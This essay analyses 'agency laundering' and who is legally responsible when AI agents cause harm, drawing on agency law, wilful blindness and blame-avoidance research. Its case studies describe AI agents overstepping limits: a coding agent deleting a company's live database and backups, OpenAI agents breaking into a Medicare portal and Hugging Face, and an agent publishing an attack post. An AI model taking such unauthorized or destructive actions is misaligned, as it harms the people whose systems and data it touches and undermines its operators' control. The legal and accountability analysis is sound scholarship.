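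*Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which thinks courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor. The firm expects them to ask whether the company or person that deployed the agent authorized what it did. It adds that a vendor and its customer can agree on which of them pays, but their contract does not bind consumers or regulators.

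An American court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which makes personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Under that theory, the vendor could be directly liable along with the employers. Agency reasoning can also limit delegation, because delegators can't authorize an agent to do what they have no authority to allow. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission, but in March 2026 a U.S. federal court temporarily blocked it because Amazon had not given permission.

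AI agents do not fit the doctrine exactly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent in that sense. The *Restatement* instead treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which is close to Ferguson's view.

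Whether a court treats an AI agent as a tool or an employee can decide a case. Suppose Scott Shambaugh identified the operator of MJ Rathbun and sued over the blog post. If the law treated the agent as an employee, the operator might have to pay for an attack the agent made while doing its job, even if the operator had been careful. But the court would first have to decide whether the agent was at fault, and it is unclear what fault would mean for software. If the agent was a tool, the court would look at the operator's own conduct, including the instruction to blog often and the failure to read the posts. Operators who had been careful would therefore have a better defense, though careless ones would face more questions about what they did.

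A third comparison, between AI agents and independent contractors, would be worse for victims. A client is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, and a common sign of a contractor is that the client sets the goal and leaves the method to them. People use AI agents the same way. If a court accepted the comparison, the person using the agent might escape liability, and the victim would have no contractor to sue. But the comparison may well fail, because someone who can change an agent's instructions or switch it off at any moment has more control than most clients.

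Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines whether agency law would improve anyone's behavior. Principals have long faced agents who know more than they do, use their own discretion and may be disloyal. They have traditionally responded by giving agents incentives, monitoring them and punishing them. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai find that computer scientists, like lawyers, have worked on getting an agent to do what its principal wants and nothing beyond that. But computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with, both of which are central to agency law.

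Outsiders, such as an insurer's policyholders, matter most in agency laundering. If a human claims adjuster commits fraud, the policyholder can sue both the adjuster and the insurer, and the adjuster can testify about what the manager said. If the insurer uses an AI agent instead, the policyholder has one fewer defendant to sue and probably loses the best witness.

### Arranging not to know

Some delegators could have found out what their agent was doing but deliberately avoided it. The closest legal concept is wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case.

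Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to make a fryer for the American market. It copied everything but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought that fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him the design was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

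SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent, which requires knowledge that they were infringing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), eight of the nine justices held that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge. It has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that some fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

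This is more than recklessness (knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk) or negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed). The lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test but still ruled against the company. The Court could see no reason to keep the lawyer in the dark except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

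The lawyer played much the same role as the committee on phlogiston studies. He did real work, reached his conclusion honestly, and gave Pentalpha a respectable opinion to cite. Pentalpha controlled the outcome by controlling what he knew. A company could do the same with an AI agent by giving it a file with the awkward documents removed.

The legal test fits less deliberate delegators poorly. The self-deceiving insurance director had doubts about the agent but never opened the test results. Those doubts may fall short of the first requirement, belief in a high probability. If the director came to trust the agent, that requirement isn't met, so successful self-deception can be a defense. It is also uncertain whether leaving the results unopened is a "deliberate action", since the Court wanted "active efforts" to avoid knowing. The director who never thought about the agent at all is at most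 negligent.

Willful blindness is an even worse fit when the person couldn't have checked the work. A shop owner who can't read code hasn't avoided learning that the payment software is faulty, because looking at the code would have taught them nothing. Perhaps they should have hired a programmer, but an owner who skips that to save money isn't trying to stay ignorant.

The first requirement is also difficult to apply to large numbers of decisions. An insurer that believes its agent gets 3% of 4,000 decisions wrong each month must be practically certain that some are wrong, but it believes that any one decision, chosen at random, has only a 3% chance of being wrong. Whether it meets the requirement depends on whether the fact that matters to the case is that some decisions were wrong or that a particular one was. *Global-Tech*, which concerned a single patent, does not settle that.

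Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and he argued that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He also doubted that wilfully blind people are always as guilty as those who know, because their guilt may depend on why they avoided knowing. A defense lawyer may have a respectable reason to avoid finding out whether a client is lying, but the landlord who switched to an agent without records so that nobody could explain a rejection has no such reason. Even the landlord is at risk only if there was something unlawful to find out, such as discrimination against some applicants, because avoiding an explanation is not itself an offense, though wilful blindness can supply the knowledge that an offense requires.

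### Offenses that require intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, still leaves some room for the defense that the AI did it. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under the current law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

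Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. When employees commit crimes for their company, American courts can attribute the employees' intent to the company. They can't do this with an AI agent, because it has no intent that the law recognizes. A company that replaces employees with agents may therefore reduce its exposure to some criminal charges without anyone planning it.

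In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, see a way around this because one part of the act covers recklessly causing damage. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and told them to exploit software vulnerabilities, in a test environment that had one indirect link to the internet. A prosecutor could call that reckless. But under this part of the act, the defendant must still have accessed the computer *intentionally*, even if they caused the damage recklessly.

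Their precedents have the same limit. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. Morris had not intended the damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent an update to the plaintiff's car. Both cases help against a defendant who meant to enter a computer system and did more harm than planned, but OpenAI can say it never meant its agents to enter one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system is the intruder.

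That answer may become less believable with repetition. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the company behind the first such incident could say it did not know what its agents might do: "Once we've had a second or third or fourth, we can't say that anymore." This is a good argument that companies now know of a risk, but it is weaker as proof that one of them intended a particular break-in. *Global-Tech* holds that even deliberate indifference to a known risk is not knowledge.

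The common law reached a similar position on animals. Traditionally, a dog's owner was liable without proof of carelessness only if the owner knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous, so an earlier bite was important evidence. The keeper of a wolf was liable for any harm its wildness caused, even the first time. Kajunju's argument resembles the rule for dogs. Ohm urged senators to consider something closer to the rule for wolves, with liability without proof of fault when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, is preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

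Civil suits are the quicker route. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Paying without explaining

These rules make it harder to escape liability by blaming an AI agent. But agency laundering is a failure to give an account, and a delegator can pay everything it owes without giving one. Moffatt got $812.02, a small sum for an airline, but probably never learned why the chatbot was wrong or why Air Canada had let it advise customers without making sure its advice was right.

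Stricter liability can reduce the need for explanations. If a company has to pay whether or not it was careless, victims do not have to prove what its managers knew. This helps victims who need the money, but it also gives their lawyers less reason to question the managers. Under rules that depend on fault or knowledge, victims win less often, but their lawyers have to find out who decided what, and why.

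Even then, a defendant may say little about its reasons. When Pentalpha's president was asked in court whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about SEB's fryer, he replied only that a patent search is not an "easy job". The jury inferred his reasons from his conduct. But most disputes never reach a jury, and an insurer that settles with the owner of the flooded kitchen can pay for the repairs without disclosing why it used the agent.

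## How to tell laundering from honest delegation

Most people who suspect a company of laundering its agency will never question its managers in court, so they have to judge from what the company says and does in public. Uber's earnings reminders and surge predictions are good examples to practice on, because they look alike but only the surge predictions count as laundering.

### Two messages from Uber

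Both kinds of message get drivers to work longer than they planned. According to *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, both also meet the first three conditions for laundering. Uber is responsible for how it gets drivers onto the road, since it checks their backgrounds, sets standards for their cars and settles disputes. Its algorithms are part of the reason a driver takes another ride. By sending the messages, Uber implies that they are reliable.

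The two kinds of message differ in how much they reveal about Uber's role. A driver told they are $6 short of a goal can see that Uber wants them to keep driving. A message about a likely surge reads more like a neutral forecast of demand. But that message can help end the surge it predicts. Suppose 300 people want rides from Times Square and only 200 drivers are nearby. If Uber predicts a surge and another 100 drivers come for the higher fares, their arrival brings fares back to normal.

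Drivers in this position "feel tricked", Alex Rosenblat writes in *Uberland*. Travis Kalanick's remark that the market sets the price doesn't explain why Uber invited them. Drivers who believe the remark will blame bad luck for their evening and won't ask why Uber sends predictions that it helps to make false.

Rubel and colleagues add that even the earnings reminders could count as laundering in an extreme case. If the app affected drivers like an addictive game, Uber would play a much larger part in their decision to keep driving than it appeared to, and would owe them an explanation of that too. Somebody would have to study the drivers to find out, because an outsider could not tell from the messages alone.

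### Five questions to ask

Rubel and colleagues do not give outsiders a test to apply, but one can derive five questions from their conditions.

| Question about the delegator | What it helps to establish | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did it know or want the outcome beforehand? | Whether it is obscuring its own part | It chose the agent for that outcome and gave another reason |
| What evidence does it have that the agent is reliable? | Whether it vouches for more than it knows | A vendor's brochure, or nothing |
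| Did it disclose that it cannot check the work? | Whether it is obscuring its own part | Only after somebody complained |
| Can it give reasons for choosing the agent and its permissions? | Whether it can account for the role it gave the agent | "The agent decided" |
| Does it take credit for successes but disown failures? | Whether it regards the work as its own responsibility | Successes are "ours" and failures are "the system's" |

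A manager who wanted the outcome may still have delegated honestly, since the chair in Democratic Chair also wanted phlogiston studies gone. To judge this, outsiders can sometimes find out which alternatives the manager turned down and whether the manager has ever accepted a result they disliked. If a chair who hoped to abolish the subject kept it because the committee voted to keep it, that would be good evidence that the committee was genuine.

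Evidence of reliability has to concern the delegated task. An agent with excellent scores on programming tests may still be bad at judging photographs of flooded kitchens. The delegator must also have had the evidence when it vouched for the agent. A test it commissioned after the first complaint might show that the agent was reliable all along, but not that the delegator had any reason to think so at the time.

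Disclosure is most useful when it reaches the people affected while they can still object or go elsewhere. A policyholder who first learns about the agent from the refusal letter can no longer pick a different insurer.

It helps to know who set an agent's permissions. Brinsa divides the responsibility among three parties. An agent's developers decide how it behaves by default and whether it asks for confirmation. The company that deploys it supplies the data and the access, and the user makes the request. It may be unfair to expect a company that only deployed an agent to explain why the model misread a file, but it should be able to explain why it connected the model to its customers' accounts.

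A delegator that takes credit for an agent's successes is admitting responsibility for the agent's work. If a bank advertises that it now decides loans in one minute, it can't easily blame the software for a wrongful refusal. Such credit-taking is useful evidence when a company denies having any responsibility for the matter, as Uber does in part when it calls itself a technology company that merely connects riders with drivers. Otherwise it is weak evidence, because nearly every company talks more about its successes than its failures.

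People who have not suffered harm can ask these questions too. Rubel and colleagues think the public has a legitimate interest in how a company steers its millions of drivers and riders, so a journalist who has never driven for Uber has some claim to an answer.

### Denial, error and secrecy

A bad answer is not always a sign of laundering. Suppose a driver goes to Times Square on New Year's Eve because the app predicted a surge, finds ordinary fares, and complains.

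If Uber answers a driver's complaint by saying that the app got it wrong and that this has nothing to do with Uber, it is plainly denying responsibility. This is not yet laundering, because the driver knows that Uber runs the app and can say so.

Uber might instead have predicted the surge because of a concert, not knowing that the organizers had cancelled it. If Uber gives the driver that reason, it has made an honest error. The driver has still wasted the evening, but Uber has told them its actual reason.

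If Uber refuses to explain how it predicts surges, it is being secretive. The driver knows that Uber is withholding something, and can keep asking or go to a regulator. Rubel and colleagues make a similar distinction about Houston's teacher scores, arguing that the school district not only failed to be transparent but also misdirected teachers who wanted reasons. Uber would misdirect the driver in the same way by saying that the market sets the price.

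A company might make an honest error, keep quiet about it for a month, and then explain it in a way that hides its own part. So it is better to judge each statement and each silence separately.

### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a technical problem while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live data and the recent backups.

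Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and that the missing records included reservations and customer sign-ups that its customers needed that weekend. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, later restored the data.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor's agent, Railway's system and "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it". According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, Crane wanted to warn others about "systemic failures" at the companies that provide such services. Brinsa puts more weight on the access PocketOS had left open, and uses the deletion to argue that people give an agent its power.

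The agent's "confession" listed the rules it had broken. Like the shopping agent's answers about the eggs, it could not explain why anybody had given the agent the chance to break them. It may not explain the agent's behavior either. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details, since some of them come from the chatbot itself.

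PocketOS did not want this outcome. Some of its customers cannot operate without its software, and it had nothing to gain from losing their records. That rules out the kind of laundering in the phlogiston case.

The company's evidence that the agent was reliable looks weaker. Giving an agent written rules is not evidence that it will follow them. Crane's complaint about how the industry markets safety suggests that PocketOS had relied partly on the vendors' assurances, as most small companies would have to.

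According to The Verge's summary of Crane's post, PocketOS had not realized that the agent could get that kind of access. This admission is embarrassing, and a founder who wanted to hide the company's part would have had good reason to leave it out, because it shows that PocketOS did not know what it had made possible. Crane can reasonably blame the vendors as well, since a request for confirmation might have prevented the deletion whatever mistakes PocketOS had made.

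So Crane's account shifts some of the blame, perhaps fairly, but does not look like laundering. Evidence about what PocketOS had told the rental businesses before April could change that judgment. If PocketOS had promised them that experienced engineers handled every change to their data, it would have been hiding its use of an agent. Telling them that agents worked on its systems would have given them a chance to object.

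Crane's accusation against the vendors is closer to a charge of laundering. A vendor that advertised protections it had not built would be vouching for its product without good grounds. If it then said only that the agent had ignored its rules, it would be hiding its own decision to sell the product without those protections. But Crane is an angry customer, so to check the accusation, an outsider would need to compare what each vendor promised with what it knew from its own tests.

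### The Medicare portal

The second case involves a longer delay and more parties. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

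Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the government on September 10, by emailing a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public. That was 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The government was slow as well. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

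The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. In its first public statement, OpenAI said "our models took actions we did not intend". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, accepted that nobody had told the agent to do it. "That's our concern here," he said, calling the incident a warning about technology developed without safeguards.

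On September 28, OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A week later Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, at which Altman had declined to appear. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon said, as quoted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). He called the breaches accidental and supported mandatory reporting of such incidents.

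OpenAI's first statement, like Sheryl Sandberg's about Facebook's advertising categories, was probably true but concerned only what the company had intended. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked for details, OpenAI said it had nothing to add. If the company had stopped there, the charge of laundering would be fairly strong. But three days later, it described the task and admitted that the model had lacked some safeguards.

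Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the breach. It is less clear whether the company should have expected something like it. Its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face could not have served as a warning, because it came to light only in July. But Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, linked the same groups of agents to attempts on other institutions' websites in May and June. OpenAI might have noticed these if it had monitored the agents more closely. If so, the company was careless, which is different from laundering.

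The vouching condition is the hardest to meet. OpenAI had not told Services Australia that the model was safe, and says that some safeguards were missing. Even if running an agent on the live internet implies that it is safe for other people's websites, Services Australia could not have relied on that assurance, because it did not know it was dealing with the agent.

The 29 days of silence look more like secrecy. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The reason is plausible, but OpenAI eventually sent a five-paragraph email with an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. In the email, OpenAI said a review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement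 lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Perhaps the company found this out in the 18 days between the two, in which case waiting had not produced a complete account.

OpenAI has said that such questions train a model to find and interpret public information, which makes it more useful to people. That is a reason to give the agent the task, but not to let a model without the full safeguards reach live websites. OpenAI has since restricted its models' network access and expanded its monitoring, which suggests that it could have done more in June.

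OpenAI does better than Uber on taking credit and disowning failures, since it apologized and called the model its own. But it apologized more fully for how it handled the breach than for its decision to run the model that way. It also says it will "take accountability" partly by helping governments develop ways to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. This could be valuable to Australia, but it is a promise, and giving an account means explaining what one has already done.

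The evidence for laundering is weak, mainly because OpenAI never vouched for the model to the people it affected. There is better evidence that OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach and then gave an incomplete account. Albanese, however, said that OpenAI had been constructive and open after the disclosure, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

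Several facts that could change this verdict are not public. Marles met Altman in September, before the government announced the breach, and says that Altman did not mention it. That silence would look deliberate if Altman already knew about the breach, but he may not have known. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review in November but released neither the report nor its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

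The agent's activity logs would also help, but neither side had released them by late September. Some security researchers then doubted that the agent had needed to hack the portal at all. OpenAI later said that the model found a way to gain non-public access, which is evidence against their view but does not show how well the government had protected the portal.

A story about a rogue agent could therefore suit both OpenAI and the government, because it draws attention away from OpenAI's missing safeguards and any weakness in the government's security. Albanese said the inquiry would examine why Australian agencies had failed to detect the breach, which is the right question for the government to ask. But the findings are unpublished, so Australians cannot tell how the inquiry answered it.

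### When the questions mislead

The five questions depend heavily on records, so an honest delegator who kept none can look guilty. Suppose a small charity lets an AI agent do the first screening of its grant applications. The director tries the agent on last year's applications, finds that it nearly always agrees with the staff, and explains the plan to applicants at a public meeting, but writes none of this down. When a rejected applicant asks two years later why the charity uses an agent, the director has left and nobody there knows the answer.

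The charity has no evidence of reliability, no proof of disclosure and no reasons to give, so on paper it looks just like the landlord whose agent keeps no records. It owes the applicant a better answer, but it has not laundered its agency, because its account is inadequate due to forgetfulness, not because it hid its own part.

An outsider could look at what else the organization has failed to record. If the charity has also misplaced its lease and half its receipts, it is probably just disorganized. The landlord's employees used to write down their reasons, but the records stopped when the landlord began using the agent. It also matters whom the missing records would have helped. The charity's records would have cleared it, so it had no motive to lose them.

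A careful launderer can make laundering look like honest delegation. Suppose a university wants fewer students to win appeals against their marks. It tries three AI agents and buys the one that rejects the most appeals. It then pays for an outside test on 200 past appeals, all easy to decide, and publishes the excellent results. It tells students that an agent will decide their appeals and that no employee will check the decisions. It also files a memo giving "consistency" as its reason for the purchase.

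The university has an answer ready for every question, and its disclosure that nobody checks the agent's work is true and better than most. But it chose the agent because it wanted the rejections, and it will tell any student who asks that it wanted consistency. An honest disclosure doesn't prevent laundering if the delegator lies about why it delegated.

To catch the university, an outsider would need evidence it did not prepare for inspection. The best evidence would be the trial results for the two agents it rejected, if an employee leaked them or a court ordered their release. The university's response to results it didn't like would also be informative. Its memo would be hard to believe if an update made the agent accept more appeals and the university went back to the old version within a week, or if staff overruled the agent only when it sided with students.

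Even good questions would produce many false accusations if laundering is uncommon. Nobody knows how common it is, but suppose that 50 of 1,000 organizations launder their agency through AI agents, and that the questions flag 40 of them. If the questions also flag one in ten of the 950 honest organizations, that adds 95 false accusations. Only 40 of the 135 flagged organizations, or about 30%, would be launderers. If launderers learned to prepare their paperwork and only 20 were flagged, the share would fall to 20 in 115, or about 17%.

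Both figures are well above the 5% expected from picking organizations at random, so either would be enough for a journalist choosing whom to investigate. A regulator deciding whom to fine would need evidence about the particular organization, such as the results of its trials or the messages its managers sent before they bought the agent.

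## What follows for organizations that adopt agents partly to avoid blame

Managers who buy an AI agent partly to protect themselves from blame are unlikely to say so in a memo. Political scientists have long studied how ministers and officials avoid blame, and they also struggle to find evidence of motive. Their work helps to explain what AI agents offer these managers, and why nobody knows how often managers use them to avoid blame.

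### Three ways to avoid blame

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, draw on the political scientist Christopher Hood's idea that blame requires people to perceive a harm and to think somebody is responsible for it. Boerbaitz, in a review of Hood's *The Blame Game*, sets out Hood's three strategies for avoiding blame. Officials can change how things look, by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. They can give formal duties to another person or body, so that the blame goes there too. Or they can choose policies and procedures that leave less to blame anyone for.

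Hood calls reallocating duties the "agency strategy", a name unrelated to AI agents. For example, officials deciding whether to release dangerous criminals early often rely on a commission of experts. Legislators use a policy strategy when they tie a benefit to inflation, so nobody has to decide each year how much to pay.

An insurer that lets an AI agent decide claims is mainly reallocating a duty, as the officials did with their commission. It is also changing its procedure, since employees no longer have to decide each claim. But a policyholder cannot recalculate the agent's refusal the way anyone who knows the inflation rate can recalculate the inflation-linked benefit. The insurer can also change how it presents the agent, calling it objective at the time of purchase and a rogue after a failure.

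Hinterleitner and Sager point out that reallocating duties and choosing policies to avoid blame work best before anything has gone wrong. An official who hands over a duty in the middle of a scandal convinces few people, so by then officials can usually only manage how events are presented. Agency laundering follows the same order, since an organization first vouches for the agent and later uses it as an excuse.

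For an organization trying to shift blame, an AI agent has one advantage over a commission, which is that it does not resist the task or reveal what it was asked to do. Officials sometimes resist taking on a risky duty, and an expert who feels misused can tell a newspaper what the minister asked for. An agent's vendor might still object or go public.

People who hand over a decision to avoid blame also find it harder to claim credit when it goes well. Hinterleitner and Sager expect officials to accept this loss more readily in fields where crises are common. It may restrain companies less than politicians, who need credit to win elections, because a company such as an insurer can keep the savings from good decisions without getting credit for them.

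### Accountability sinks

The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a structure in which complaints can't reach anyone. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner".

Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel company where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later arrives and the room is not ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done. Davies says an accountability sink has to "break a link", meaning it stops the complaints of people affected by a decision from changing how the system works.

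By this test, using an AI agent creates a sink only when complaints can't have any effect. That happens if the employee who answers the policyholder's call can only read out the agent's note, rather than reopen the claim, and nobody counts the calls.

An accountability sink also differs from agency laundering. An insurer that openly says an agent decides its claims, but has no complaints department, has built a sink without hiding anything. The chair who packed the committee on phlogiston studies laundered agency without a sink, because the angry scholars could go to the chair's office at any time, though they got a misleading answer there.

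In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies concludes that some managers build sinks to protect themselves, but that other sinks appear because organizations make decisions in bulk. He had first wanted to write about what bad people managers were. A Working Library recounts his example of Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines. Nobody there seems to have explicitly decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep the audience, and this led to the false stories. An insurer could get a similar result by giving its AI agent a target for payouts and nothing else.

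Davies also proposes as a law that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a captain cannot undo a shipwreck but still has to answer for it. The law is more plausible if it also covers decisions that people could have changed at the time. This version still excuses the hotel clerk, and it suggests that a complaints department is of little use if its staff cannot change anything.

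### Evidence about motives

The most direct evidence that people use AI to escape responsibility comes from Freisinger and Schneider's study of a fictional layoff, published in full in 2024 after an earlier version titled *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (2021). Participants had to choose which employees would lose their jobs when a site closed. Some decided in their own right, and others stood in for a colleague who was ill. According to stol.it's *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI-Nutzung*, about 58.5% of the first group were willing to leave the choice to an AI system, compared with 49.3% of the stand-ins. Hüholt and Szech report that in the interviews, the main motive for delegating was relief from responsibility.

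A manager may want that relief to sleep better after a layoff, rather than for protection from other people's anger. It is also unclear why stand-ins delegated less than the other group. They may have had less responsibility to escape because it was not fully theirs, or they may have thought they had no right to pass on a job they were doing for someone else. And interviewees gave other reasons for using the AI, such as its fairness and its ability to analyze a lot of data.

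In a second experiment, participants judged layoffs from the position of those affected, and 36% accepted the AI's decisions. In the interviews, 56% rejected such decisions as "heartless". Participants also expected human decision-makers to take personal responsibility in such cases, which many delegators wanted to avoid.

The layoff was fictional, but managers do use AI this way. HR Dive reports a survey by ResumeTemplates.com in which 59% of managers who use AI at work said they use it when deciding whom to lay off. In the same survey, 43% said they occasionally left AI unsupervised. Although 91% said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, they can only do that if they review it. These are self-reports, and the managers could be using AI to save time rather than to avoid blame.

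*Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a wide range of survey answers about whom companies expect to blame, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. This fits the Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible. Such disagreement lets each person hope that somebody else will be blamed, but it also means that no particular manager can rely on an agent to avoid blame. Expectations about blame also don't prove why a company bought the agent.

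In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when a mistake follows the algorithm's advice. They may also have read the recommendation as a sign of what their superiors wanted. Either way, the result doesn't show why anybody adopted the system. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressures, so avoiding blame may be only one of their concerns.

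Very little is known about what happens in boardrooms. A director who admits to wanting relief from blame may be helping a future plaintiff, a risk that participants in an experiment don't face. Hinterleitner and Sager argue that the problem is just as hard in government. If blame avoidance works well, there are few scandals to study, and even proof that a reform reduced blame would not show that anybody intended it to.

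They suggest comparing fields where the risk of blame differs, or working backward from an arrangement to the decisions that created it. Researchers could apply this to insurers. If many more insurers let agents refuse claims than let them approve claims, and both practices saved the same amount on staff, cost alone would not explain the difference. But refusals may cost more to handle because customers dispute them, so internal documents would be better evidence.

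### When the agent is also better

Most organizations that want to avoid blame will also have other reasons for using an agent. Suppose an insurer's staff get 200 of 4,000 claims wrong each month, while an AI agent gets 120 wrong and costs less. The directors also hope customers will be angry with the software instead of with them. Does that hope make it wrong to adopt the agent, or do the directors act wrongly only if they later fail to give an account?

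Adopting an agent partly to avoid blame is arguably wrong even before any customer complains, because directors who hope not to have to answer to customers are planning to neglect a duty. That hope can also lead them to buy a worse agent. Suppose one agent gets 3% of claims wrong and records its reasons, while a rival gets 4% wrong and keeps no record. Directors who wanted protection might choose the rival, even though it makes more mistakes. At 4,000 claims a month, 40 more customers would get a wrong decision each month.

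The opposing argument is that 80 fewer customers a month get a wrong decision if the insurer replaces its staff with the better agent, whatever its directors' motive. If the motive alone made the purchase wrong, the insurer could correct it by appointing directors with better motives who bought the same agent, which would make no difference to customers. Boerbaitz reports that Hood takes a similar view of an agency head who gives some of the office's duties to an advisory board after a failure. Asking whether the change was meant to deflect blame or to improve the agency can be a false choice, because it may do both.

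Boerbaitz objects that researchers can rarely establish whether officials acted to avoid blame, which weakens Hood's claim that this motive explains so much of what they do. But the same objection supports judging organizations by how they behave, because outsiders can find out whether an insurer explains its decisions more easily than whether its directors hoped to avoid blame.

Some reasons for wanting to avoid blame are decent. The public may be furious with a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but it rarely hears about a judge who detains someone harmless. This gives judges a reason to detain too many people, and their decisions may be fairer if some of the blame can fall on an AI system's recommendation. A bank might also want to protect its loan officers from customers who threaten them.

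Under Rubel and colleagues' definition, the directors launder their agency only if they fail to give a proper account, so the second argument seems right about laundering. But their hope of avoiding blame affects what a proper account has to include. If they would have bought the agent without that hope, saying that it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes is a nearly complete account. If the hope decided the purchase, that account omits the main reason. Before they buy, the directors could ask themselves whether they would still want the agent if customers were certain to blame them for everything it did.

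### What public bodies owe

A public body may owe people a fuller account than a company does. Schmitz and Bryson argue that citizens grant public bodies their power on condition that those bodies pursue the goals elected representatives set. Citizens cannot judge whether a body is meeting that condition if nobody there will explain its decisions. Also, while a policyholder can change insurers the next year, someone refused a disability benefit by the state cannot apply for it elsewhere.

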